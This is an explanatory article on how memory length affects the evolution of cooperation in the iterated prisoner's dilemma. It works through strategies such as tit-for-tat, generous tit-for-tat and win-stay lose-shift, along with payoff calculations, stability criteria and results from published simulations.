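# Memory in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: how remembering past moves affects the evolution of cooperation

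## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and what counts as memory?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. It is the standard model of direct reciprocity, which is cooperation that depends on the prospect of meeting again. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the one-round game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it with a story about two prisoners. Defection is the better choice in a single round whatever the other player does, but not necessarily over many rounds, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. How well players can respond depends on what they remember, so evolutionary game theorists ask what players must remember, and how much, for cooperation to spread and last in a population.

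### The game and its payoffs

Four numbers set the payoffs of a round. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. When only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), although both players would rather have R than P. Repeated play needs a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

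Most work on memory uses a simpler special case, the donation game. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. This gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c in any round, whatever the other player does, which simplifies the algebra. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

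A repeated game also needs a rule for when it stops. If both players know which round is the last, they can defect in it without being punished later. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Modellers avoid this by leaving the end open. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), for instance, each round is followed by another with a constant continuation probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose the other player cooperates first and then copies one's last move. Always cooperating earns an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ), while always defecting earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating earns more when δ exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is 1/3, or an average of one and a half rounds.

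Most research on memory considers the limit in which the game never ends and a player's payoff is the long-run average per round. Opening moves then usually don't matter. This average may not exist if a player has unlimited memory. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) mention a player who cooperates once, defects twice, cooperates four times and so on, so that the running average never settles. The average always exists if both players have finite memory.

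Players can also make implementation errors, in which they play the opposite of the move they intended. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) give each player a small probability ε of making this error, so an intended probability p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.01, a player who always intends to cooperate does so in 99 rounds out of 100 on average. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, get the same effect by keeping every probability between ε and 1 − ε.

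### Strategies with no memory and with one round

A memory-0 strategy cooperates with the same probability in every round, whatever happened before. Its two pure, or deterministic, cases are always defect (ALLD) and always cooperate (ALLC). A player who decides each round by tossing a coin also has memory 0.

A reactive-1 strategy depends only on the other player's last move. It is written (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is (1, 0). Baek and colleagues also call this class "memory-1/2", because it uses only one of the two moves from the last round.

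A memory-1 strategy uses both players' last moves, so it needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are usually ordered CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) explain how the strategy classes nest in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*. A reactive strategy is a memory-1 strategy with the same probability after CC as after DC, and the same probability after CD as after DD. A memory-0 strategy has the same probability after all four outcomes. Six strategies come up repeatedly.

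| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defect |
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | g | 1 | g | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability g |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate if both made the same move |
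| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation |

Papers define GTFT differently. Baek and colleagues fix g at 1 − c/b. At that level, a permanent defector collects bg = b − c a round, the same as a cooperator would, so any more forgiveness would give the defector the higher payoff. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses the name for any g between 0 and 1.

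WSLS and Grim differ in only one entry, the response to mutual defection, but this has a large effect once players make mistakes. Suppose two WSLS players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The round is DC for the player who slipped and CD for the other, so both defect in the next round. Their moves now match, so both return to cooperating. Two Grim players also reach mutual defection after a slip, but they stay there unless both slip in the same round. Baek and colleagues call WSLS a self-cooperator and Grim a self-defector because, as errors become rarer, WSLS's rate of cooperation with itself approaches one and Grim's approaches zero.

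### Longer windows, and how many strategies they hold

Both constructions extend to n rounds of memory. A reactive-n strategy has 2ⁿ cooperation probabilities, one for each possible sequence of the other player's last n moves. A reactive-2 strategy is written as its cooperation probabilities after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the older move first, so CD now means that the other player cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is (1, 1, 1, 0). Two-tits-for-tat, which defects if either of the last two moves was a defection, is (1, 0, 0, 0). Grim has the same vector, but its entries refer to both players' moves in the last round, so readers need to know the strategy class to interpret a vector.

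A memory-n strategy assigns a probability of cooperating to each possible history of both players' moves over the last n rounds, and there are 4ⁿ such histories. In a pure strategy, every probability is 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 4ⁿ pure strategies: 16 with one round of memory, 65,536 with two, and about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ with three. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) misprints the second figure as 64,536, in both the preprint and the published version. Checking every three-round strategy at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

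There are too many three-round strategies to enumerate, so researchers sample them at random, study a few by hand, or restrict themselves to a smaller class, such as reactive-n strategies or counting strategies. Counting strategies depend on how many times players cooperated in the last n rounds, but not on which rounds. A counting strategy that depends only on the other player's moves has n + 1 cooperation probabilities, one for each possible count. One that keeps separate counts for both players has (n + 1)².

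| Rounds in memory | Other player's count only | Reactive-n | Both players' counts | Memory-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ |

The entries are numbers of pure strategies. Counting greatly reduces the number of strategies, but as Glynatsi and colleagues point out, it does not reduce how much a player has to remember. To update a count over the last n rounds, a player has to drop the oldest move, and knowing what that move was requires remembering the whole sequence.

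The meaning of "memory" also varies between papers. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) begin with memory-m strategies over the full set of histories, then restrict their analysis to strategies that track only the two totals, because a player's payoff over the last m rounds depends only on those totals. The order of moves may still help a player decide what to do next. A result about "long memory" in their sense therefore applies to the fourth column of the table and may or may not hold for the fifth.

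### A window of rounds is not the only kind of memory

All the strategies so far depend only on a fixed number of the most recent rounds. A finite-state machine instead has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies what to play and which state to enter after each possible move by the other player. A state can store one fact about the past for as long as the game lasts.

*Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) defines memory depth as the smallest n for which both players' last n moves are enough to determine a strategy's next move. TFT has depth one, even when written as a machine with two states. But another two-state machine has infinite depth. In its first state it always cooperates, in its second it copies the other player's last move, and it switches states every time the other player cooperates.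 Whether it defects in response to a defection therefore depends on whether the other player has cooperated an odd or even number of times so far. Both states produce the same moves during a run of mutual cooperation, so the last n moves, however large n is, may not show how the machine will respond to the next defection.

The number of states is therefore a poor measure of memory. Gaffney and colleagues show that if a machine with S states has finite depth, their algorithm can find that depth by searching at most S² steps back through the history. If the machine is still ambiguous beyond that point, its depth is infinite. The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of S, which is manageable for the machines people actually use. Some strategies need more memory than any finite machine has. Go-By-Majority, for example, cooperates if the other player has cooperated at least half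 the time, so it needs a running total that can grow without limit.

Grim falls between the two kinds of memory. If it looks only at the other player's moves, it needs the entire history to follow its rule, "defect for ever after the first defection". The table above lists it as memory-1 because a Grim player can also use its own last move. If it defected last round, it can infer that someone defected before that. This inference fails if the player can defect by mistake. A memory-1 Grim player that does so keeps defecting, whereas a machine that reacts only to the other player's defections would carry on cooperating.

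### How two strategies turn into payoffs

Once both players have strategies with finite windows, the game becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. For two reactive players the calculation takes a few lines. Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run rates at which they cooperate. Player 1 cooperates with probability q₁ after a defection and p₁ after a cooperation, so x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂, where r₁ = p₁ − q₁. In the same way x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Solving the pair gives

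x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂),

and player 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ a round. Wolfe and Plotkin, who give the payoff in closed form, call r the degree of reciprocity: it is 1 for TFT and 0 for ALLC, ALLD and the coin-flipper.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a GTFT player with forgiveness 1/3, written (1, 1/3), meets a coin-flipper, written (1/2, 1/2). The coin-flipper cooperates half the time and has r₂ = 0. The GTFT player has r₁ = 2/3, so it cooperates at the rate 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3. The GTFT player earns 3 × 1/2 − 2/3 ≈ 0.83 a round, and the coin-flipper earns 3 × 2/3 − 1/2 = 1.5.

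The general method takes longer but gives the same answer, and unlike the shorter one, it also works for memory-1 strategies and those with longer memories. The states of the chain are the four outcomes of the last round, with the GTFT player's move first. After CC or DC, the coin-flipper has just cooperated, so the GTFT player always cooperates, and the next outcome is CC or CD with probability 1/2 each. After CD or DD, the GTFT player cooperates with probability 1/3, and the next outcome is CC, CD, DC or DD with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The coin-flipper cooperates half the time, so the long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are the averages of these two sets of probabilities: 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Weighting the payoffs 2, −1, 3 and 0 by these shares gives 5/6, or 0.83, as before.

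For memory-n strategies, the states are the 4ⁿ possible joint histories of the last n rounds. Each history can be followed by only four histories, because a new round adds one move by each player and drops the oldest round. The probability of each transition is the product of the two players' probabilities of making those moves. The researcher puts these probabilities in a matrix M, finds the distribution v that satisfies v = vM and sums to one, and uses it to weight the payoffs. The matrix has 16 rows for two rounds of memory and 64 for three, so a single pair of strategies is easy to analyze, but there are too many pairs to analyze them all.

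Including errors makes the model more realistic, but there is also a technical reason to include them. Without them, v can depend on how the game began. Two TFT players who open with cooperation cooperate forever, two who open with defection defect forever, and if only one opens with defection, they take turns defecting. Any positive error rate lets play move between these three patterns, so there is a single long-run distribution. For TFT, the formula then gives a cooperation rate of ε/(1 − (1 − 2ε)) = 1/2, however small ε is. Two such players earn 1 a round, whereas error-free players who both open with cooperation earn 2.

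### Equilibrium, stability, drift and robustness

The coin-flipper earned 1.5 against the GTFT player's 0.83. A player in a population of such GTFT players would still do worse by becoming a coin-flipper, because GTFT players earn 2 a round with each other. In a large population, a mutant's success depends on how its payoff compares with the residents' payoff, and residents mostly meet each other.

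In this setting, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to itself, meaning that no other strategy earns more against it than it does. The (1, 1/3) player meets this condition. An opponent who cooperates at rate x receives 3(1/3 + 2x/3) and loses x, for a net payoff of 1 + x. This payoff is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2, while ALLD gets only 1. The calculation holds for opponents with any memory because it depends only on their rate of cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it is a Nash equilibrium and also "nice", meaning never the first to defect.

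Evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the early 1970s, is a stronger requirement. Write π(X,Y) for the payoff of X against Y. A resident Y is evolutionarily stable if every mutant X satisfies either π(Y,Y) > π(X,Y), or else π(Y,Y) = π(X,Y) together with π(Y,X) > π(X,X). A rare mutant then always does strictly worse than the residents. GTFT fails this test against ALLC. Without errors, the two behave identically towards each other and all four payoffs equal 2, so neither condition holds. This problem is general in repeated games, where many strategies differ only in how they would respond to moves that nobody makes.

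ALLC can therefore spread among GTFT players by neutral drift, meaning by chance alone, because selection does not act against it. Tkadlec and colleagues describe how this undoes cooperation. While defectors are absent, a GTFT population drifts towards a mixture with ALLC, and once these unconditional cooperators are common, ALLD invades.

Since strict stability asks too much, finite populations need a different yardstick, and chance supplies one. If a mutant earns exactly what everybody else earns, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually takes over, so the mutant succeeds with probability 1/N. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a resident evolutionarily robust if no mutant replaces it with a probability above 1/N. Neutral replacement remains possible. When payoffs have only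 a weak influence on who copies whom and the population is large, their criterion for a resident Y to be robust against a mutant X becomes approximately

π(X,X) + 2π(X,Y) ≤ π(Y,X) + 2π(Y,Y).

Unlike the Nash condition, this condition includes what mutants earn from each other. Suppose a mutant machine defects in the first round, and from then on always cooperates with anyone who also opened with a defection and always defects against everyone else. It earns 2 with its own kind and 1 against the (1, 1/3) residents, who get −1/3 from it. The left side is 2 + 2 = 4 and the right side is −1/3 + 4 = 3.67. So although the (1, 1/3) strategy is a Nash equilibrium, selection favours its replacement by this mutant. With forgiveness of 1/4 instead of 1/3, the two sides become 3.5 and 3.75, and selection no longer favours the mutant. Any advantage the mutant has comes from remembering throughout the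 game whether its opponent opened with a defection.

### The standard simulation

Most numbers in this literature come from one kind of simulation. In the version by Glynatsi and colleagues, 100 players all start as ALLD. One player then switches to a mutant strategy with cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The mutant strategy either takes over the population (fixation) or dies out before the next mutant appears. The simulation repeats this at least 10 million times and records how often each successive resident strategy cooperates with itself. Random draws never produce a probability of exactly 1, so no resident is strictly nice. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore count a resident as a partner if it cooperates at least 95% of the time after full cooperation and meets the other conditions.

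Between mutations, players imitate. Tkadlec and colleagues describe the usual rule. A learner picks a role model at random, compares payoffs, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(learner's payoff − role model's payoff)]).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the learner copies the other player with probability 1/2, regardless of payoffs. At very large β, the learner copies only players whose payoff is at least as high as its own.

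Suppose k players use the mutant strategy. Each of them plays the N − k residents and the k − 1 other mutants, and the average over these games is the mutant's payoff; *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* writes out the corresponding averages for both groups. Let D(k) be the mutants' average payoff minus the residents'. The number of mutants rises when a resident copies a mutant and falls when a mutant copies a resident. Such meetings are equally likely in both directions, so only the imitation probabilities differ, and the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is g(k) = exp[−βD(k)]. From this ratio follows the probability that a single mutant takes over:

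φ = 1 / [1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)⋯g(N − 1)].

If payoffs make no difference, every g equals 1 and φ is 1/N, as it should be.

The following examples use b = 3, c = 1, N = 100, β = 1 and no errors. For one ALLD player among ALLC players, D(k) is c + b/(N − 1), or 1.03, at every k, and the formula gives φ = 0.64. For one ALLC player among defectors, D(k) is −1.03 at every k and φ is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so it effectively never takes over. A (1, 1/3) player, which remembers one move, takes over from defectors about once in 2,000 attempts. This is well below the 1 in 100 for a neutral mutant, because (1, 1/3) players earn less than the defectors until there are 27 of them. But events of that frequency will occur many times in a simulation with 10 million mutants.

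Baek and colleagues use a different version of the process, called a Moran process. At each step, one random player dies and a copy of another player, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, takes its place. When the list of strategies is short, they can also calculate the result without a simulation. They compute the fixation probability for every pair of strategies, then build another Markov chain in which each state is a population where everyone uses the same strategy. From this chain they calculate the share of time that the population spends with each strategy.

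Researchers assume that mutants are rare to speed up the computation, since they can then use the formula for φ instead of following every act of imitation. The assumption also ties the results closely to the Nash equilibria of the game. Tkadlec and colleagues object that experiments with people suggest mutation rates far above the level at which the approximation is valid. In their simulations, cooperation rates change a great deal when mutants arrive more often.

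## How does remembering one round let cooperation start and last?

In a population that plays ALLD, everyone earns 0. An ALLC mutant loses c in every round and gets nothing back, so it earns less than the residents, and it would still earn less than ALLD players if it became common. If b = 3, c = 1 and the continuation probability is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and two ALLC players earn 20 each. Against a defector, an ALLC player loses 10 and the defector gains 30. If a share x of the population plays ALLC and players meet at random, ALLC earns 20x − 10(1 − x) and ALLD earns 30x, which is 10 more for any value of x.

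Against ALLD, a TFT player stops cooperating after the first defection, so it loses only 1 and ALLD gains only 3. Two TFT players still earn 20 each. A lone TFT mutant among defectors scores −1 to their 0 because it has no one to cooperate with. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested in 1981 that TFT could overcome this disadvantage if the first TFT players were close relatives, or if they lived near each other and so met more often than by chance. Their paper, which also announced that TFT had won Axelrod's computer tournament, set off what Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, calls an avalanche of further work.

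The amount of clustering that TFT needs is small. If a fraction r of a rare TFT player's games are with other TFT players, it earns 20r − (1 − r), which is more than 0 when r exceeds 1/21. In general the condition is

r > c(1 − δ) / (b − cδ).

ALLC could also invade with enough clustering, but only if r > c/b, which is 1/3 here. Remembering one move therefore reduces the clustering required from a third of all games to less than a twentieth. If δ is 0, the two conditions are the same, because a TFT player never gets a second round in which to use its memory.

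Without clustering, TFT does well only if it is common enough for its players to meet each other by chance. With a share x of TFT players, TFT earns 20x − (1 − x) and ALLD earns 3x, so TFT replaces ALLD if x is above 1/18 and dies out if x is below it. The general threshold is c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)]. It falls sharply as the same players meet more often, from 1/2 when δ is 0.5 to 1/198 when δ is 0.99.

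### A single mutant in a finite population

A single mutant's share of an infinite population is zero, so its strategy can't reach any threshold, but in a finite population it may reach one by chance. Among 100 players in the ten-round game, TFT players earn less than the defectors until there are seven of them, and a run of lucky replacements can raise their number to seven.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculated when this happens more often than it would for a neutral mutant. Their model is a Moran process in which a parameter w sets how much payoffs affect fitness. When w is small, selection favours a mutant X replacing a resident Y in a population of N players if

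(N − 2)π(X,X) + (2N − 1)π(X,Y) > (N + 1)π(Y,X) + (2N − 4)π(Y,Y).

For TFT against ALLD in the ten-round game, this reduces to 15N > 42, so three players are enough. As N grows, the condition approaches π(X,X) + 2π(X,Y) > π(Y,X) + 2π(Y,Y), which is the robustness criterion with the inequality reversed. Dividing both sides by three shows that mutants must earn more than residents when mutants make up a third of the population. Researchers call this the one-third law. TFT satisfies it because its threshold of 1/18 is far below a third.

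The law also gives a minimum length for the game. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT needs more than 2.5 rounds on average in a large population and more than 8.5 in a population of three. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), Nowak and colleagues get minimums of 3 rounds for a large population, 6.75 for four players and 10.5 for three. TFT does best in populations of intermediate size. Small populations are harder because a player who helps one of only two or three competitors gives up a lot of relative fitness. Very large populations are also harder unless w is tiny, because they give selection many steps in which to remove TFT while it is rare.

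"Favoured" here means only that a mutant's chance of taking over is higher than the neutral chance of 1/N. In a population of 100, a favoured mutant can still die out 98 times in 100. The result shows that TFT can get started without relatives or clusters, as long as it has repeated attempts.

### Mistakes, and how much to forgive

So far we have assumed that players make no mistakes. Suppose one of two cooperating TFT players defects by accident. In the next round, the other player copies that defection while the first copies the other's cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another mistake returns them to cooperation or leaves them both defecting. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, so TFT cooperates with itself only half the time.

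How much TFT loses to errors depends on the payoffs and the length of the game. In the donation game, it loses half its payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs it loses a quarter, falling from 3 to 2.25, and Karl Sigmund points out in Discover's *Forgiveness Math* that a player choosing at random would do just as well. In games that average ten rounds, with an error rate of 0.01, about four in five TFT pairs finish without an error.

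Forgiveness ends the retaliation, but too much of it rewards defectors. To find the limit, let the residents play (1, g). A mutant that cooperates at rate x receives cooperation at rate g + (1 − g)x. It earns

b[g + (1 − g)x] − cx = bg + [b(1 − g) − c]x.

The mutant does best by always cooperating if the last bracket is positive, and by always defecting if it is negative. The bracket is zero at g = 1 − c/b, which is the highest safe level of forgiveness. This is the limit because a cooperative move lowers the mutant's payoff by c and raises its chance of receiving b in the next round by 1 − g, so cooperating is worthwhile only if b(1 − g) is at least c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can safely forgive two defections in three.

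Many accounts of GTFT instead give one in three, which is the figure for Axelrod's payoffs. Those payoffs set two limits on g. ALLD earns 5g + (1 − g) a round against (1, g), which is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/2. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 3g on average, compared with 6 for cooperating twice, and so does better by defecting if g is above 1/3. Both limits must hold, so g can be at most 1/3. In the donation game the two limits are equal. According to Discover, Per Molander had already arrived at one in three in the 1980s.

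Forgiveness also makes it harder for a strategy to get started, because a forgiving player keeps giving to defectors. The payoff formula for reactive players gives the following figures for a long game with b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.01.

| Forgiveness g | Share of the population needed to out-earn ALLD | Rate of cooperation with its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 91.5% |
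| 1/3 | 26.5% | 97.1% |
| 1/2 | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| 2/3 | No share is enough | 98.5% |

Without errors, the share needed is cg/[(b − c)(1 − g)], which reaches 100% at g = 1 − c/b. Errors lower this limit on g slightly, to about 0.66, so in the last row ALLD does better even when everyone else plays GTFT. The strategy that cooperates best with itself is thus the worst at invading, while TFT can invade from 1% but cooperates with itself only half the time. Forgiving one defection in ten raises cooperation from 50% to over 90%, which is most of the possible gain.

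### Tit-for-tat opens the way

One way around this trade-off is for one strategy to start cooperation and another to sustain it. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found this in simulations they published in 1992 as *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. They filled a population with 100 reactive strategies with randomly drawn probabilities, let them play with occasional errors, and let each strategy's share of the population grow or shrink according to its payoff.

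According to Discover, Nowak's first runs ended in cooperation only because the random number generator he had written produced some strategies, including TFT, too often. With a fair generator, ALLD won consistently. After two weeks of these results, Nowak and Sigmund noticed that starting with as little as 1% TFT in the population led to cooperation instead.

The runs with TFT followed a regular pattern. For about 100 generations, ALLD spread and TFT came close to extinction. Then the defectors ran out of players to exploit, TFT recovered, and ALLD declined. By about generation 300, GTFT had replaced TFT, and no other strategy in the population could invade GTFT.

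A population with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT shows why the defectors' early success undoes them. In the error-free ten-round game, a few defectors spread in a mixture of ALLC and TFT if TFT's share is below 10/27. But TFT earns more than the population average whenever its share is above 1/18, however the rest divide between ALLC and ALLD. So if TFT's share starts between these two levels, both TFT and ALLD grow at the expense of ALLC. Eventually the defectors meet mostly TFT players and earn very little.

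GTFT can later replace TFT because players make errors. In the long game with 1% errors, TFT players earn 1 a round from each other, while a single (1, 1/3) player among them earns 1.88. Forgiveness helps a player among retaliators but hurts it among defectors, so GTFT spreads only after TFT has removed most of the defectors. Sigmund compares TFT to a police force that is needed for a time and then dies out.

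Nowak and Sigmund's population contained only the strategies they had put into it, and Sigmund says that evolution stops in a final state like this only when the set of strategies is limited. If mutants keep appearing, ALLC can drift into a GTFT population and make it vulnerable again.

### Adding one's own last move

A reactive player responds only to the other player's last move. If one of two cooperating reactive players defects by mistake, that player remembers a cooperation and the other remembers a defection, so they respond differently. If they also remember their own moves, both can tell that their moves did not match. Two WSLS players both defect after such a mismatch, then return to cooperation in the next round. Over the round with the mistake and the round of mutual defection, the player who made the mistake gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2, and the other player gets −1 and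 then 0.

Each slip therefore leads to three defections, counting the slip itself. A pair of (1, 1/3) players also averages three defections per slip, and at an error rate of 0.01 both strategies cooperate with their own kind 97.1% of the time. WSLS corrects mistakes far better than TFT but no better than a moderately generous reactive strategy.

WSLS's main advantage over GTFT is that it exploits ALLC. If a WSLS player defects by mistake against an ALLC player, the moves don't match, so it defects again. The ALLC player goes on cooperating, so the WSLS player keeps defecting and earning 3 a round until one of them makes another mistake. Over a long game, the WSLS player defects half the time. With 1% errors, an ALLC mutant in a WSLS population earns 0.51 a round and the residents earn 1.94, so selection removes the mutant. In a (1, 1/3) population, an ALLC mutant earns 1.96 and the residents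 earn 1.94, so the mutant can spread.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, did not expect this strategy to succeed. They had extended their simulations to probabilistic strategies that respond to both players' last moves, and they now let mutation introduce new strategies as the population evolved. WSLS, which they called Pavlov, was the most successful. They attributed this to its two advantages over TFT: it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. Exploiting unconditional cooperators also protects WSLS indirectly from defectors, because it stops these easy targets from becoming common.

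Against ALLD itself, WSLS is a weaker defence than TFT. A WSLS player that cooperates and meets a defection will defect in the next round, see that the moves matched, and cooperate again. It does this forever, so ALLD receives b every second round and earns b/2 on average. WSLS residents earn b − c from each other. They do better than the defector only if b − c > b/2, which means b > 2c. A single defection gives the same condition, since the player who tries it gets b and then 0 instead of b − c twice. At b = 3 and c = 1 the residents earn 2 and ALLD earns 1.5. At b = 1.5 and c = 1 the residents earn 0.5 and ALLD earns 0.75, although GTFT would still be safe there with forgiveness up to 1/3. (WSLS is the shortest of the all-or-none strategies, and the longer ones tolerate higher costs because they punish for longer.)

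The same alternation makes WSLS a poor invader. It loses an average of c/2 a round against ALLD, and without errors it must make up more than c/(b − c) of the population to earn more than ALLD does. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is half of all players, while TFT needs about one in a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also notes that WSLS does poorly where many players defect unconditionally or move at random.

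WSLS can still invade in a finite population. By the one-third law, selection favours WSLS replacing ALLD in a large population if c/(b − c) is below 1/3, which means b > 4c. If b is too small for this, TFT can still help WSLS invade by displacing the defectors first. A lone WSLS player earns 1 a round against TFT, exactly what TFT players earn from each other, and two WSLS players earn nearly 2 a round together, so WSLS faces no barrier to invading a population of TFT players.

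*Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) models a finite population with mutation and errors, using only four strategies: always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC), tit-for-tat (TFT) and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Selection favours ALLD when the benefit of cooperation is below a critical value, and WSLS when it is above. Selection never favours TFT, but including TFT lowers that critical value. Nowak's *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* similarly describes TFT as a catalyst for cooperation among defectors and WSLS as the better strategy for maintaining cooperation afterwards.

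### Reactive and memory-1 strategies compared

These results come from different models, so they don't show how much cooperation remembering one's own move adds. To measure this, Baek and colleagues (2016) ran the same evolutionary process on four sets of strategies: deterministic reactive, stochastic reactive, deterministic memory-1 and stochastic memory-1. The stochastic strategies could cooperate with any probability between 0 and 1. The population had 100 players and the error rate was 0.01. The study fixed the benefit b at 1 and varied the cost c, so c is also the cost-to-benefit ratio.

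There are only four deterministic reactive strategies: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. A TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 for a neutral mutant. ALLC then replaces TFT because it avoids the long retaliation that follows mistakes, and ALLD replaces ALLC, sometimes after a period of anti-tit-for-tat. The population keeps repeating this cycle but spends 61.9% of its time at ALLD. Replacing ALLD is harder than replacing TFT or ALLC, because a single TFT player among defectors only matches their payoff until a second one appears, while a single ALLC player among TFT players or a single defector among ALLC players has an advantage from the start. ALLD remained the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection.

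If players also remember their own last move, there are 16 deterministic strategies, including WSLS. When the cost of cooperation is low, no mutant is more likely than a neutral one to replace WSLS, and the population spends 26.0% of its time at WSLS and 10.9% at ALLD. When the cost is high, it spends 7.8% at WSLS and 26.6% at ALLD. An equal share among 16 strategies would be 6.25%, so these shares are more substantial than they look beside the 61.9%. They also reflect fairly weak selection. Under strong selection and low costs, the share of WSLS approaches 100%.

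For very weak selection, Baek and colleagues can calculate which strategy does best at each cost.

| Strategies available | Cost-to-benefit ratio up to which a cooperative strategy does best | That strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reactive | None | – |
| Stochastic reactive | About 0.25 | A generous strategy like GTFT |
| Deterministic memory-1 | About 0.46 | WSLS |
| Stochastic memory-1 | About 0.45 | A variant of WSLS |

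Remembering one's own move therefore matters most at ratios between about 0.25 and 0.45, where selection favours a cooperative strategy among memory-1 players but not among reactive players. The upper end is close to the ratio of 0.5 at which ALLD begins to earn more than WSLS residents. Players with no memory always evolve towards defection.

Randomness has less consistent effects. Reactive players need it when costs are low, because they cannot be generous without it. When costs are high, deterministic reactive strategies produce slightly more cooperation, since exact TFT mutants appear more often and can reinvade ALLD. For memory-1 players, randomness reduces cooperation at low costs. It allows mutants close to WSLS that selection barely opposes, and ALLD can invade some of these more easily. With randomness, most residents also only approximate WSLS, playing (1, 0, 0, x) with x below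 1, so they take longer to recover from mistakes.

Such variants did little for cooperation at high costs in the simulations, even though they can resist ALLD where WSLS fails. ALLD earns bx/(1 + x) against (1, 0, 0, x), so residents playing this strategy are safe from it if x is below b/c − 1, which is 1/2 at b = 1.5 and c = 1. But after a mistake, both players have to start cooperating in the same round. Getting from mutual defection back to cooperation takes them six rounds on average at x = 1/2 and 118 at x = 0.1, compared with one for WSLS.

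That result depends partly on how mutants arise. Baek and colleagues had drawn each probability uniformly between 0 and 1, so few values were near either end. When they drew mostly extreme values instead, cooperation rose only slightly at an error rate of 1% but a good deal at 0.01%, especially at intermediate costs. The successful residents at the lower error rate were close to Grim, in that they nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation and rarely cooperated otherwise. Such strategies recover slowly from mistakes, but this reduces their payoffs little when mistakes are so rare.

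The choice of mutants also explains why, at costs just above the range where WSLS variants do best, weak selection favours (0, 1, 0, 0), a strategy that cooperates only after being exploited. ALLD would earn more than these residents, but a random draw almost never produces exactly ALLD. Against nearly every mutant that does appear, (0, 1, 0, 0) ends up always defecting. When both players use (0, 1, 0, 0), an occasional error starts a long run in which one cooperates and the other defects, worth (b − c)/4 a round on average. Remembering one's own move can therefore help both cooperative and mostly defecting strategies persist.

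Baek and colleagues concluded that more complex strategies do not guarantee more cooperation. They did not test players who remember two rounds, but expected the extra round to help most at the costs where WSLS is unstable.

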